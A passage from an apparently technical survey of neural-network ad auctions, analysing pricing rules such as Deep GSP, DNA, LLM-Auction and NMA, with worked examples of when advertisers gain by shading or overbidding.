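where G(b) is the probability that the highest rival bid is below b, and g is its density. The advertiser shades by G/g, so it shades more when it is already likely to win and when few rival bids lie close to its own. If all n bidders draw their values from the same uniform distribution starting at zero, each bids (n − 1)/n of its value in equilibrium, which is half with two bidders and 90% with ten. As the survey points out, an advertiser has to estimate how its rivals bid in order to find its best bid, and this can be very hard. In a second-price auction it needs only its own value.

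### Deep GSP's shortcut

Zhang and colleagues considered two exact ways to price the winner in Deep GSP. The platform could run the network backwards layer by layer, but this fails when a layer's weights have no well-behaved inverse. Or it could use binary search, which repeatedly tests a bid and halves the remaining range depending on whether the score is too high or too low. Narrowing a range of $10 to about a cent takes ten halvings, and each requires another run of the network. Zhang and colleagues judged binary search too slow for a live auction, which usually must finish pricing within ten milliseconds.

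Instead they used the way Deep GSP builds its score, as the bid times a multiplier π(b, x). If the next ad scores r_next, the shortcut charges the winner

p = r_next / π(b, x)

The multiplier π changes with the bid, unlike the click rate in the old rule. The true critical price p\* solves p\* · π(p\*, x) = r_next. The shortcut instead divides r_next by the value of π at the winner's actual bid. Since π is the score divided by the bid, the shortcut price equals the winner's bid times the ratio of the next score to the winner's score.

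Zhang and colleagues give a three-ad example with a hand-written score of (bid/10)^0.4 × (click rate)^0.7. Ad 1 bids 10 with a click rate of 0.1 and scores 0.1995. The next ad scores 0.1904. The shortcut divides 0.1904 by ad 1's multiplier of 0.01995, which is its score divided by its bid, and gives a price of 9.54.

The critical price p\* is the price at which ad 1's score equals the next ad's score. This requires (p\*/10)^0.4 = 0.954, so p\* = 10 × 0.954^2.5, or about 8.89. Ad 1 keeps first place with any bid above that, but its price depends on which bid the advertiser submits.

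| Ad 1's bid | Price under the shortcut | Gain per click if a click is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.54 | 0.46 |
| 9.5 | 9.25 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 8.96 | 1.04 |
| 8.9 | 8.90 | 1.10 |

The advertiser more than doubles its gain by bidding 9 instead of 10. With exact pricing, it would pay 8.89 and gain 1.11 at all four bids.

For this score, the shortcut price works out as

p = b^0.6 × (p\*)^0.4

The price is a weighted geometric average of the winner's bid and the critical price, with more weight on the bid. If the exponent on the bid in the score were 1, the winner would pay the critical price. If it were close to 0, the winner would pay almost its own bid. An exponent of 0.4 puts the auction between second-price and first-price, somewhat nearer to first-price.

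An advertiser doesn't know the critical price in advance, so it risks losing if it lowers its bid, and the general condition accounts for this risk. Suppose there is one slot and the critical price is equally likely to fall anywhere from zero to some level above the advertiser's value. The expected payment is then proportional to b²/1.4, where b is the bid. At the truthful bid, it rises 1.43 times as fast as it would if truthful bidding were optimal. The best bid is 70% of value, which gives the advertiser 22.5% more expected utility than bidding truthfully.

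Zhang and colleagues note that 9.54 is close to a first price, but add that Deep GSP, unlike a first-price auction, is provably incentive compatible with one slot. But their proof requires the critical price, and 9.54 is not that price. Earlier in the paper, they concede that the shortcut may not strictly preserve incentive compatibility.

The shortcut can also reward overbidding when the multiplier rises with the bid, because the next score is then divided by a larger number. Suppose the score is b^1.5, so the multiplier is the square root of b, and the next score is 8, which a bid of 4 would match. An advertiser with a value of 9 that bids 9 pays 8/3, or 2.67. If it bids 16, it pays 8/4, or 2.00. Both prices are below the critical price of 4.

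But a bid of 16 is risky. If the critical price is 12, the bid wins at a price of 10.39, which is more than the click is worth. When the critical price is uniform over a wide enough range, the best compromise is to bid 25% above value. Deep GSP's training penalty doesn't prevent this overbidding, because it applies only when the score falls as the bid rises.

### What an average error near 1 can hide

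The shortcut price may be much more accurate with a trained network than with the hand-written score. Zhang and colleagues report that, in their industrial data, the multiplier was "not so sensitive to the bid". To check the prices, they ran the slow binary search offline and divided each shortcut price by the exact one. The average ratio was 1.009 when they trained for revenue alone, and between 0.988 and 0.999 for the five other mixtures of goals. In the example above, the ratio for ad 1 is 1.07.

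The averages show that the shortcut changes the overall level of prices very little, but they are weaker evidence about incentives, partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. If half the winners pay 10% too much and the other half 10% too little, the average ratio is exactly 1, yet the overcharged winners can gain by bidding below their value and the undercharged ones may gain by bidding above it. Zhang and colleagues don't report how widely the ratios vary.

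The average ratio also depends on how close the auctions are. With the hand-written score, the ratio is (b/p\*)^0.6. If winners typically bid only 1.5% more than they need to, the average is about 1.009, the same as in the revenue-trained system, even though the price follows the bid closely. Such narrow wins are plausible in an auction with hundreds of candidate ads, but an advertiser in a niche with few rivals could win by a much larger margin and pay a much larger excess.

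A narrow win limits the benefit of shading. A winner that lowers its bid and keeps its place can save at most the difference between the shortcut price and the critical price, so shading would save very little if every winner's ratio were close to 1. Overbidding has no such limit, because when the multiplier rises with the bid, the price keeps falling as the bid grows. A ratio measured at today's bids doesn't show how far the price would fall.

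A more direct test would change one winner's bid without changing the ad's position, and record whether the price changes. The price would stay constant under exact pricing.

### An exact inverse for the min-max network

DNA avoids the approximation, because its min-max score makes it possible to calculate the critical price directly.

Let s be the next ad's score. The winner keeps its place if its own score is at least s. Since the score is the smallest of the group results, every group must reach s. A group's result is the largest of its lines, so it reaches s as soon as any one of them does. And each line reaches s at a bid that takes one subtraction and one division to find. So within a group, the lowest of these bids is enough, and across groups, the winner needs the highest of the group requirements:

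p = max over q of [ min over z of e^(−w_qz) · (s − w′_qz · x′ − α_qz) ]

As before, q indexes the groups and z the lines within a group.

For example, suppose a network has two groups. Group 1 contains the lines b and 2b − 3, and group 2 contains 0.5b + 2 and b − 1. If the winner bids 5, group 1 gives 7 and group 2 gives 4.5. The winner's score is the smaller of the two, 4.5, and the next ad scores 4.

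| Group | Line | Bid at which the line reaches 4 | Bid the group needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | 4 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 2b − 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.5b + 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | b − 1 | 5 | 4 |

The higher of the two group requirements is 4, so the winner pays 4. With a bid of 4, group 1 would give 5 and group 2 would give 4, for a score of 4. The winner's bid of 5 isn't used to calculate the price, so the winner could not have paid less by bidding 4.5.

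The formula that Liu and colleagues printed swaps the two indices, taking the maximum over lines and the minimum over groups. It also happens to give 4 in this example, but it gives the wrong price for the groups {b + 1, 2b − 6} and {b + 2, 2b − 8}, again with a next score of 4. The lines reach 4 at bids of 3 and 5 in the first group, and 2 and 6 in the second. The correct price is the larger of 3 and 2, which is 3. The printed formula takes the smaller of 3 and 2, then the smaller of 5 and 6, and sets the price at the larger result, 5, so a winner that had bid 4 would pay more than its bid.

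Swapping the two lines in the second group changes the printed formula's result from 5 to 3, even though the network stays the same. The formula is almost certainly misprinted, and a live system that charged advertisers more than they bid would probably have drawn complaints within hours.

Computing the inverse takes little computation. With DNA's 5 groups of 20 lines, the platform solves 100 simple equations for each winner and never reruns the network. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017) described the same idea before DNA, in a design for selling a single item called MyersonNet. MyersonNet passes each bid through a min-max network and converts the runner-up's result back into a bid for the winner. In the version that Guo and colleagues used for comparison, each bidder has its own network with 5 groups of 5 lines.

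For auctions of several items at once, *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* trains a second network to set the prices. This network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1, and the bidder pays that fraction of the value it reported for the items it won. The bidder therefore never pays more than its reported value, but the fraction can depend on its own bid. Training is meant to reduce the estimated gain from misreporting, which is a weaker safeguard than a price formula that doesn't use the winner's bid.

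DNA's formula gives the exact critical price only if the winner's other features would stay the same at a lower bid. Suppose an extra dollar raises the score by 0.30 directly and lowers it by 0.10 through another feature, such as the ratio of the bid to the advertiser's usual bid. The score is then 0.20 × bid, so a bid of $5 scores 1.0. If the next ad scores 0.8, the critical price is $4.00. The formula keeps the other feature at its current contribution of −0.50, solves 0.30p − 0.50 = 0.8, and charges $4.33. If the advertiser had bid $4.10, it would have kept its place and paid $4.03. So even when the platform inverts the network exactly, an advertiser can gain by bidding below its value if its bid also enters the network through a second input.

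### When a language model writes the ads into an answer

In the auctions described so far, a winner's critical price depends only on the next ad's score. When a language model writes ads into the text of an answer, there may be no next ad. A higher bid instead makes some answers more likely and others less likely, so the price is computed with Myerson's integral, which requires the expected number of clicks at every lower bid.

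Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Auction*, describe such a system, built at Alibaba. The model reads the user's question and profile, the candidate ads and the bids, then writes an answer that may mention any number of the ads. Training rewards answers according to the ads' bids times their predicted click rates, with a penalty for badly inserted ads. It also discourages the model from drifting away from its original behaviour, and the number β sets the strength of this pull. If training succeeds perfectly, the probability of answer y is proportional to

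π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where π₀ is the original model's probability and R is the reward. A higher bid then raises the advertiser's expected clicks, or at least never lowers them.

For this ideal model, Zhao and colleagues derive the truthful payment:

P(b) = b·A(b) − β · log( Z(b) / Z(0) )

A(b) is the ad's expected click rate with bid b. Z(b) is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) over every answer the model could write, and Z(0) is the same sum with this advertiser's bid set to zero. With n advertisers, the platform needs n + 1 such sums for each question, and calculating them exactly takes too much computation. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a first-price rule, under which an advertiser pays its own bid for each click.

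A utility maximizer will shade. In equilibrium, its bid satisfies

b = v − β · A/V

where A is the ad's expected click rate at that bid and V is the variance of its click rate across the answers the model might write, both averaged over the rivals' bids. The formula follows from the general condition. For a first price, the best bid satisfies v − b = A/A′, just as in the survey's formula, and in this model A′ = V/β.

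The number of clicks gained from a higher bid depends on the variance V because raising the bid can only shift probability from some answers to others. If all the likely answers give the ad the same click rate, V is zero and a slightly higher bid gains no clicks. V is large, and a higher bid gains many clicks, when some answers feature the ad prominently and others leave it out. A large A encourages shading because an advertiser that raises its bid pays more for every click it would have got anyway. A larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour, so each extra dollar bid gains fewer clicks for the same V.

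Suppose the model either recommends an ad, with a click rate of 40%, or leaves it out. Suppose also that β is 0.2 and that at a bid of $2 the model recommends the ad in half its answers. Then A = 0.20 and V = 0.04, so the advertiser should bid 0.2 × 0.20/0.04 = $1 below its value per click. If a click is worth $3, the best bid is therefore $2, which earns an average of 20 cents per answer, while a truthful bid earns nothing.

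In the same example, the model recommends the ad in 90% of its answers at a bid of about $3.10. There A is 0.36 and V is only 0.0144, so the best bid under the formula is $5 below value, and $3.10 is the best bid for an advertiser with a value of about $8.10. That advertiser already gets almost all the clicks it can, so a higher bid would mostly raise the price it pays for them.

In practice an advertiser would not know β or V, and both A and V change with the bid, so the advertiser would have to try different bids and see how its clicks responded. The formula also does not cover bids at the lowest or highest level the platform allows. It applies only to utility maximizers; Zhao and colleagues prove that a value maximizer with a return target has no reason to shade under this rule.

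These results describe a perfectly trained model, so Zhao and colleagues tested how bids affected a real one. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 12,000 questions with 100 real ads from a shopping platform and random bids from 1 to 100. A second language model generated the questions and simulated the users' clicks.

To test monotonicity, they took held-out questions, picked one ad for each, and set its bid to 1, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 while keeping the other bids fixed. Before training, the bid had no meaningful relation to clicks. After three rounds of training, higher bids consistently brought higher click rates. To test continuity, which the equilibrium proof requires, they raised one ad's bid from 1 to 100 on a new question and sampled 200 answers at each level. Clicks rose gradually, without the sudden jump that occurs when an ad wins a slot.

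The monotonicity result is an average over many questions, so clicks could still fall as the bid rises for some of them. The continuity test covers a single question, and a click rate near 50% measured from 200 answers has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the test could easily miss small dips. The trained model seems to respond to bids roughly as the theory requires, but the tests are too coarse to show that the shading formula gives the right bid for a particular advertiser.

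The revenue results don't account for shading. In the simulation, Zhao and colleagues' system earned 170.86 per question, 60% more than MOSAIC, an earlier auction that chooses among finished answers. They drew the bids at random and counted each click at the full bid, so the comparison shows only which system earns more from a given set of bids. Advertisers who pay their full bids would have reason to lower them.

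First prices are not the only option for ads in generated text. Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, get a simple formula for Myerson payments by giving bids a smaller role. Their platform writes an answer in segments. For each one it gathers a few sources, some of them ads and one an ordinary page without advertising, and picks one at random to feed to the language model. Bids change only the probabilities of the sources. The sum over all possible answers shrinks to a sum over a handful of sources, and the payment, before multiplying by the click rate, is

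p = b·(x(b) − 1) + r + (λ/q) · ln( x(b) / x(r) )

Here x(b) is the probability of choosing the ad with bid b, q is the ad's relevance weight, λ limits the influence of bids, and r is a minimum bid that screens out ads too weak to justify displacing ordinary content. Suppose r is $1, λ/q is 1, and raising the bid from $1 to $3 increases the ad's probability from 27% to 73%. The payment is then 3 × (0.73 − 1) + 1 + 1 = $1.19. The advertiser pays only when the user clicks on the ad, so the platform divides by 0.73 and charges $1.63 per click. A first-price auction would have charged $3 per click.

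Han and Dai prove that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy for one segment at a time. An ad in the first segment changes the text that later segments continue from, which may change the ad's relevance there. If it does, an advertiser could have a reason to bid above its value early in an answer, and the single-segment proof would not rule this out.

### Estimating the payment from samples

When the payment has no convenient formula, a platform can rerun the auction at lower bids and use the results to estimate Myerson's integral. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this for banner images in *Diffusion Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads*. Several advertisers share one banner, and each submits a bid and a caption, such as "Nike shoes". A diffusion model, which makes an image by gradually removing noise, draws a scene that combines the captions. When two bids are equal, the model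 follows both captions jointly. As one bid rises above the other, it increasingly follows that advertiser's caption alone. The platform generates several images and shows the one with the highest total value according to the bids.

An advertiser's value for an image is its private value times an alignment score between 0 and 1, which the image-recognition model CLIP computes by comparing the image with the caption. Here x(b) is the expected alignment score at bid b. To price a bid of 1, the platform can run the auction at bids of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, join the resulting scores with straight lines, and subtract the area under the lines from b·x(b). With 5 images per auction, the 20 lower bids require 100 extra images for each advertiser. Generating them is slow, which Sun and colleagues call the method's main disadvantage.

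They tested the incentives in two scenes, each with two advertisers. One had McDonald's fries and a Pepsi can in a cafeteria, and the other had a Louis Vuitton handbag and an H&M shop on a city street. They fixed the second advertiser's bid at 0.3, ran the auction at 21 bids for the first advertiser, and averaged 5 runs at each bid. The alignment rose with the bid, apart from small dips. They also computed the relative regret, which is the most the first advertiser could gain by misreporting, divided by its utility from truthful bidding. It stayed below 4% for all the first advertiser's values they tried, from 0.1 to 0.9, and was mostly much lower.

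This is encouraging, but the test is easier to pass than it looks. Sun and colleagues computed both the price and the advertiser's utility from the same averaged curve. If that curve never falls, the calculated regret is zero on the tested bids, however far the curve is from the true average. The 4% therefore reflects dips in the sampled curve, some of which may be noise. A stricter test would compute the price from one set of images and the advertiser's utility from a fresh set. The sample is also small, with two scenes and one rival bid.

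Sun and colleagues also tried a price that is faster to compute. The platform reruns the auction without a given advertiser and charges that advertiser the amount by which the others would have been better off. Truthful bidding would then be the best strategy if the platform always found the best possible image. But the platform only picks the best of a few random images, so the price depends partly on chance. In the same two scenes, the relative regret was mostly below 10%, about ten times as high as with the integral. In five scenes where they ran each auction only once, with 50 images, the average regret was below 15% in every scene.

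The faster, harm-based price may have an advantage over Myerson's integral, which protects only against false bids and assumes that the caption is public and fixed. An advertiser might also gain by describing its product in a way that shifts the image further towards that product. Sun and colleagues argue that harm-based prices discourage this too, but they did not test it experimentally.

A platform could also estimate the integral with less computation by testing one random lower bid instead of the whole grid. If z is equally likely to be any number from 0 to b, the average of b·x(z) equals the area under the curve from 0 to b. The platform can therefore charge b·(x(b) − x(z)), which is the right price on average and takes one extra run per advertiser. For example, if a bid of 0.8 gives an alignment of 0.6 and a random test bid of 0.3 gives 0.4, the advertiser pays 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.16.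 The same method would work for a language model whose expected clicks rise with the bid. But individual prices would vary a lot, and some would be negative because the test run gave the advertiser a better result than the real one, so advertisers would have to accept charges that are fair only over many auctions.

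## Several ad slots and advertisers with different goals

When an advertiser that misses the top slot can still get the next one, it can gain under GSP by bidding below its value, even if the platform ranks ads by a fixed formula and charges the exact critical price.

Edelman and colleagues show this with the three advertisers from their Overture example, who value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The top slot gets 200 clicks an hour and the second slot gets 199, whichever ads fill them, so the platform ranks by bid alone. If everyone bids truthfully, the $10 advertiser wins the top slot, pays $4 a click and earns (10 − 4) × 200 = $1,200 an hour. If it bids $3 instead, it drops to the second slot, pays $2 a click and earns (10 − 2) × 199 = $1,592.

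The top slot brings one more click but raises the hourly bill from $398 to $800. The extra click therefore costs $402, and it is worth only $10. For two neighbouring slots with α₁ and α₂ clicks and prices p₁ and p₂, each extra click in the higher slot costs

(α₁p₁ − α₂p₂) / (α₁ − α₂)

A utility maximizer gains by moving down a slot when each extra click in the higher slot costs more than its value per click. If the second slot got only 100 clicks, each extra click would cost (800 − 200)/100 = $6, and the $10 advertiser would do best to bid truthfully. It would gain by moving down only if the second slot got more than 150 clicks.

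The critical price is too high here because it charges $4 for each of the 200 clicks, although the advertiser could have had 199 of them with a bid just over $2. Myerson's payment charges $2 for each of those 199 clicks and $4 for the last one, an average of $2.01. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction gives the same price by charging each advertiser for the value the others lose because it is present. Here the $4 advertiser loses one click and the $2 advertiser loses 199.

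The problem remains with a learned score. Even with a perfectly monotone network and exact critical prices, the $10 advertiser can face the same choice between 200 clicks at $4 each and 199 at $2 each.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

For several slots, Zhang and colleagues claim only that Deep GSP has at least one symmetric Nash equilibrium. This is a set of bids at which no advertiser would rather have another slot at the price that slot's current holder pays. If slot i gets β_i clicks at a price of p_i, the advertiser in it, with value v_i, must satisfy

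β_i(v_i − p_i) ≥ β_j(v_i − p_j) for every other slot j

This condition is stricter than an ordinary Nash equilibrium for moves up the page, because an advertiser that takes a higher slot actually has to beat the current holder's bid, which is usually more than the price the holder pays.

Truthful bids fail the condition when the slots get 200 and 199 clicks, because $1,200 is less than $1,592. The condition holds if the $4 advertiser bids $2.01 and the other two bid truthfully. The $10 advertiser then earns $1,598 in the top slot, and the $4 advertiser would earn $398 in either slot. The bid of $2.01 comes from a formula that Edelman and colleagues derive for an auction in which the price rises until advertisers drop out:

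b = v − (α_k / α_{k−1}) · (v − b_{k+1})

Here k is the slot the advertiser gets if it drops out now, and b_{k+1} is the price it pays there. The closer the two slots are in clicks, the further the advertiser bids below its value. With 100 clicks in the second slot, the $4 advertiser would bid $3.

The existence of such an equilibrium helps an advertiser much less than truthfulness would. The $4 advertiser has to bid about half its value, and it can't work out that bid without knowing what the next advertiser down is bidding. Edelman and colleagues assume that advertisers have learned one another's values through long experience. There may also be many equilibria. With 200 and 100 clicks, and the other two advertisers bidding truthfully, any bid from $3 to $6 by the $4 advertiser gives an equilibrium, so the price of the top slot can double.

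Learned ranking adds two difficulties. First, the condition uses one price for each slot, while a network may require different bids from different ads for the same slot. Second, the bids would have to stabilize while Taobao keeps updating the ranking model. Zhang and colleagues measured incentives only for a single slot, so their experiments don't show how much advertisers could gain by shading their bids when there are several slots.

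### Why value maximizers bid truthfully

DNA has several slots too, but Liu and colleagues assume a different kind of advertiser. Wilkens, Cavallo and Niazadeh (2017), in *GSP*, define a value maximizer by three preferences:

- Among outcomes within its price limit, it prefers the one with the most value, however much more it costs.
- If two such outcomes have equal value, it prefers the cheaper one.
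- It prefers any outcome within the limit to any outcome that exceeds it.

In the simplest case, an advertiser will pay up to its value per click, v. If it also requires a return on investment (profit divided by cost) of at least γ, this limit falls to v/(1 + γ). For example, an advertiser that values a click at $10 and requires a return of 100% will pay up to $5, so its truthful bid is $5.

Truthful bidding is optimal for such an advertiser with any number of slots if the allocation is monotone and the winner pays the critical price. To prove this, we hold the rivals' bids fixed, let m be the advertiser's limit, and assume that higher slots get more clicks.

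1. Each slot k has a threshold t_k, the lowest bid that wins slot k or a better one. Monotonicity guarantees that every bid above t_k also does so. The thresholds never fall as we move up the page.
2. Slot k costs t_k per click, whatever bid won it.
3. A bid of m wins the best slot whose threshold is at most m. Its price is therefore within the limit.
4. A lower bid wins either the same slot at the same price or a worse slot with fewer clicks.
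5. A higher bid wins either the same slot at the same price or a better slot that costs more than m.

No other bid gives the advertiser a better outcome than m. Wilkens and colleagues exclude exact ties, where m equals the threshold for a better slot and a slightly higher bid would win it.

Like Myerson's theorem, the proof covers any score that meets the two conditions, including a neural network's. But it depends on exact prices. With the earlier score b^1.5 and Deep GSP's pricing shortcut, suppose an advertiser with a limit of $9 faces a critical price of $10. If it bids $9, it misses the slot, but if it bids $16, it wins and pays about $7.91, which is within its limit.

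The definition describes an extreme preference. In the example with 200 and 199 clicks, a value maximizer with a limit of $10 stays in the top slot, even though giving up one click would save it $402.

### Whether advertisers are value maximizers

Liu and colleagues base their argument on two ways of buying ads on Taobao. With Optimized Cost Per Click, advertisers set an upper bound on their bids. With Multi-variable Constrained Bidding, they limit their budget and their average cost per click or sale. Both groups want as many clicks or sales as possible within those limits, and auto-bidding software calculates the most they should pay for each page view. This is good evidence about the goals advertisers can select, but weaker evidence about whether they would pay hundreds of dollars for one more click.

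Wilkens and colleagues, two of whom worked at Yahoo, argue more broadly that advertisers often don't maximize profit. Brand advertisers are typically told to reach as many people as they can within a budget. Advertisers who want immediate sales often try Yahoo's products with a small budget, measure their return, and then spend more if it is high enough. They pass up some profitable clicks because those clicks would bring the return below target. Every dashboard and spreadsheet that Wilkens and colleagues had seen in practice started from average costs, but an advertiser maximizing profit would need to know the cost of the extra clicks.

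But the theorem requires a limit on the price in each auction, and a limit on the average price creates a different incentive. Suppose an advertiser will pay up to $5 per click on average, and one click has a critical price of $2 and another $7. A bid of $5 wins only the first click, while a bid of $8 wins both at an average of $4.50. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) makes this point about value maximizers with a target return, who can bid above value in some auctions and still meet the target overall. According to *Auction Design for Bidders with Ex Post ROI Constraints* (2023), an average limit suits advertisers who enter many auctions a day and care only about what they spend per unit of value. That describes a large part of online advertising, including Taobao's advertisers with limits on average cost. For them, DNA's theorem covers the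 limit that the software reports in each auction, but not how the software chooses it.

Advertisers may also care about clicks and cost together. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024), a survey, places the two standard goals on one scale, where the advertiser maximizes value minus some weight times payment. The weight is 0 for a value maximizer and 1 for a utility maximizer. In the example with 200 and 199 clicks, dropping a slot loses $10 of value and saves $402, so truthful bidding is a mistake for any weight above 10/402, or about 0.025. With 200 and 100 clicks, dropping a slot loses $1,000 of value and saves $600, so truthful bidding is best for every weight from 0 to 1.

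An advertiser may instead want the highest return on investment, a goal that *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) studies alongside profit. The $10 advertiser's return is 150% in the top slot and 400% in the second. The table shows which slot is better for this advertiser under each goal.

| Goal | Slots with 200 and 100 clicks | Slots with 200 and 199 clicks |
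|---|---|---|
| Most profit | Top | Second |
| Most clicks at up to $10 each | Top | Top |
| Highest return on investment | Second | Second |

The truthful bid of $10 wins the top slot, so the same auction with the same bids is truthful for some advertisers but not others. Wilkens and colleagues doubt that any advertiser maximizes only return, because one who did would buy only the cheapest click available.

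A platform cannot solve this by switching from GSP to VCG. VCG is truthful for utility maximizers, but its lower prices mean that value maximizers can gain by overbidding. Suppose the $4 advertiser is a value maximizer and bids $11 to take the top slot from the $10 advertiser. Under VCG, it pays for the one click the $10 advertiser loses and the 199 clicks the $2 advertiser would have had. It therefore pays $2.04 per click, well below its $4 limit, and gets one more click than it would by bidding truthfully.

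Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2022), a team that included several of DNA's designers, acknowledge in *Utility Maximizer or Value Maximizer* that an auction may include both types of advertiser. They first consider charging VCG prices to utility maximizers and GSP prices to value maximizers. This works if the platform knows each advertiser's type. If it has to ask, a value maximizer can claim to be a utility maximizer and pay less for the same slot. They also point out that advertisers can easily change their target returns to get into the other group.

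They set a price for each slot that doesn't depend on the winner's declared goal. The price is the higher of a VCG-style price based on the nearest utility maximizer below and the value of the nearest value maximizer below. The auction places the value maximizers first, then lets each utility maximizer take the slot that gives it the most profit, starting with the lowest value. In one example, a value maximizer with a value of 8 ends up above a utility maximizer with a value of 9, who prefers a cheaper slot.

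Lv and colleagues prove that neither kind of advertiser can gain by misreporting its value or its goal. Their auction may fall short of the maximum total value the slots could produce, but it guarantees at least half of it. No truthful auction that matches GSP and VCG when all advertisers have the same goal can guarantee more than 80%. Lv and colleagues' auction also ranks ads by values and known slot click rates, so a platform could not simply attach its prices to a learned score. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Sponsored Search Auction Design Beyond Single Utility Maximization*, consider advertisers with goals in between, who act as value maximizers only up to a private threshold. They also find a truthful auction that guarantees a fixed fraction of the maximum value.

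### Evidence about advertisers' goals

A required return can make even a profit-seeking advertiser behave like a value maximizer. If the advertiser requires a return of γ and bids the most it will pay, a click must be worth at least (1 + γ) times the price. The advertiser has no reason to move down a slot if (1 + γ) times the price covers the cost of each extra click in the higher slot. In the example with 100 clicks in the second slot, the price is $4 and each extra click costs $6, so a required return of 50% is enough. With 199 clicks in the second slot, it would have to be almost 10,000%.

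Wilkens and colleagues applied this kind of test to over 100,000 auctions for ads in Yahoo's homepage stream, from a short period within one day. If every advertiser required a return of 100%, then in 80% of the auctions no advertiser could have gained by misreporting. At a required return close to 200%, the same was true in virtually all of them. The data included bids but not required returns, so the result depends on whether advertisers actually require returns that high. It also depends on the page layout, because shading is more attractive when slots have similar click rates.

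*Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* cites a 2021 study by Golrezaei and colleagues that found signs of return constraints among advertisers on AdX, Google's display ad exchange. This supports part of the value-maximizer model. But an advertiser that requires a minimum return might still want to maximize profit while meeting it, in which case the size of the required return matters.

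Bids from a single period cannot show whether advertisers maximize profit or value. Hal Varian found in 2007 that profit maximization could explain search advertisers' bids with fairly small errors. Wilkens and colleagues reply that value maximization would explain the same bids with no error, because any bid could be the advertiser's true limit. For the same reason, the perfect fit is not evidence for their model. A more useful test would be to vary how many clicks the second slot gets. As the slots became more alike, profit maximizers would shade their bids more, while value maximizers would keep bidding the same amount.

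### When an ad's clicks depend on its neighbours

The arguments so far assume that each slot gets a fixed number of clicks. In practice, a cheap product with a large picture may draw clicks away from the ad above it, and a friend's hiking post can add clicks to the ad below it. Economists call these effects externalities. They undermine the value-maximizer proof because a higher slot may bring fewer clicks. They also complicate equilibrium because an advertiser can't judge a slot without knowing which ads will surround it.

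Liao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NMA*, therefore rank whole lists of ads. Their Neural Multi-slot Auction, built for the food delivery platform Meituan, predicts each ad's click rate in each possible list and gives list θ the score

S(θ) = Σ_j μ_j · b_j · q_j(θ) + λ(θ)

Here q_j(θ) is the predicted click rate of ad j in that list. One network sets the ad's weight μ_j and another sets the list's bonus λ(θ), and neither network uses the bids. The list with the highest score wins. If every weight is 1 and every bonus is 0, the auction is ordinary VCG. Training adjusts the weights and bonuses to raise more revenue.

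To price ad A, the platform finds M, the highest score among the lists without A. It then subtracts R(θ), the part of the winning list's score that does not come from A's bid. The price per click is

p_A = (M − R(θ)) / (μ_A · q_A(θ))

Suppose the weights are 1, the bonuses are 0, and only three lists are available. A bids its true value of $5, B bids $2 and C bids $3.

| List | A's click rate | Rest of the score, R | Total score | A's price per click | A's gain per showing |
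|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10% | 0.08 | 0.58 | $3.20 | $0.18 |
| C, then A | 8% | 0.27 | 0.67 | $1.63 | $0.27 |
| C, then B | none | 0.40 | 0.40 | none | $0 |

The auction puts A in the second slot. A could get the first slot by bidding more than $9.50, but it would gain less there. In general, A's gain from any list that includes it is

(μ_A · v_A · q_A(θ) + R(θ) − M) / μ_A

If A bids its value v_A, the first two terms in the brackets add up to the list's score, and M does not depend on A's bid. The list with the highest score is therefore the best for A. Liao and colleagues work through a case with three lists, but the argument holds for any number of lists.

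The proof is for utility maximizers. Liao and colleagues also assume that budgets are unlimited, advertisers can judge the value of a click accurately, and the platform knows the click rates in each list. They describe GSP, Deep GSP and DNA as not truthful. This does not actually contradict Liu and colleagues, because the two teams consider different kinds of advertisers.

The assumption about click rates matters more here than in a one-slot auction, where a wrong prediction gives no advertiser a reason to misreport. Suppose A's true click rate in the list "C, then A" is 5% instead of the predicted 8%, so its gain there falls to about 17 cents per showing. A would then do slightly better by bidding $10 and getting the first slot, where it gains 18 cents. If the predictions for A were too high by the same proportion in every list, A would have no reason to do this.

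With 20 candidate ads and four slots, as in Liao and colleagues' experiments, there are 116,280 possible lists. They suggest that a platform could use a separate module to generate fewer lists. The proof would hold only if that module did not use the bids. Elahi and colleagues' feed generator doesn't use them, and they also charge VCG prices and claim truthfulness for utility maximizers.

Liao and colleagues tested their auction against GSP on 1% of Meituan's traffic from 20 to 26 April 2022. Revenue per thousand ads shown rose by 11.9% and the click-through rate by 6.5%. The test is weak evidence about truthful bidding, because it excluded most of the traffic and advertisers had only a week to respond.

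*A Joint Auction Framework with Externalities and Adaptation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also from Meituan, lets a store and a brand bid together for a shared ad. Its network arranges ads and ordinary listings on the same page. As in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, each advertiser pays a fraction of its reported value, and training penalizes regret, the amount an advertiser could gain by misreporting, but does not rule it out. Fang and colleagues calculate regret for utility maximizers. *Contextual Generative Auction with Permutation-level Externalities for Online Advertising* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also trains its payment rule to reduce regret.

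In Fang and colleagues' experiments, regret stayed below 0.001, with bids between 0 and 1 in the simulated markets. That is small, but it excludes anything an advertiser might gain from getting better neighbours. The network takes account of surrounding items when it arranges the page, but the formula for an advertiser's utility gives each slot a fixed click rate.

The model also treats the store and the brand as a single advertiser. Suppose a click is worth $2 to the store and $3 to the brand, and they need a combined bid of $4 to win. The store could bid $1 and leave the brand to bid the other $3. Whether this saves the store money depends on how the network divides the payment, and regret for the pair does not measure that saving.

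Fang and colleagues argue that a little regret is acceptable because advertisers rarely find the best misreport, given how hard it is to search for. This is plausible for a shop owner who sets bids by hand, but less so for bidding software, which can easily try many bids.

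## When past bids train the next auction

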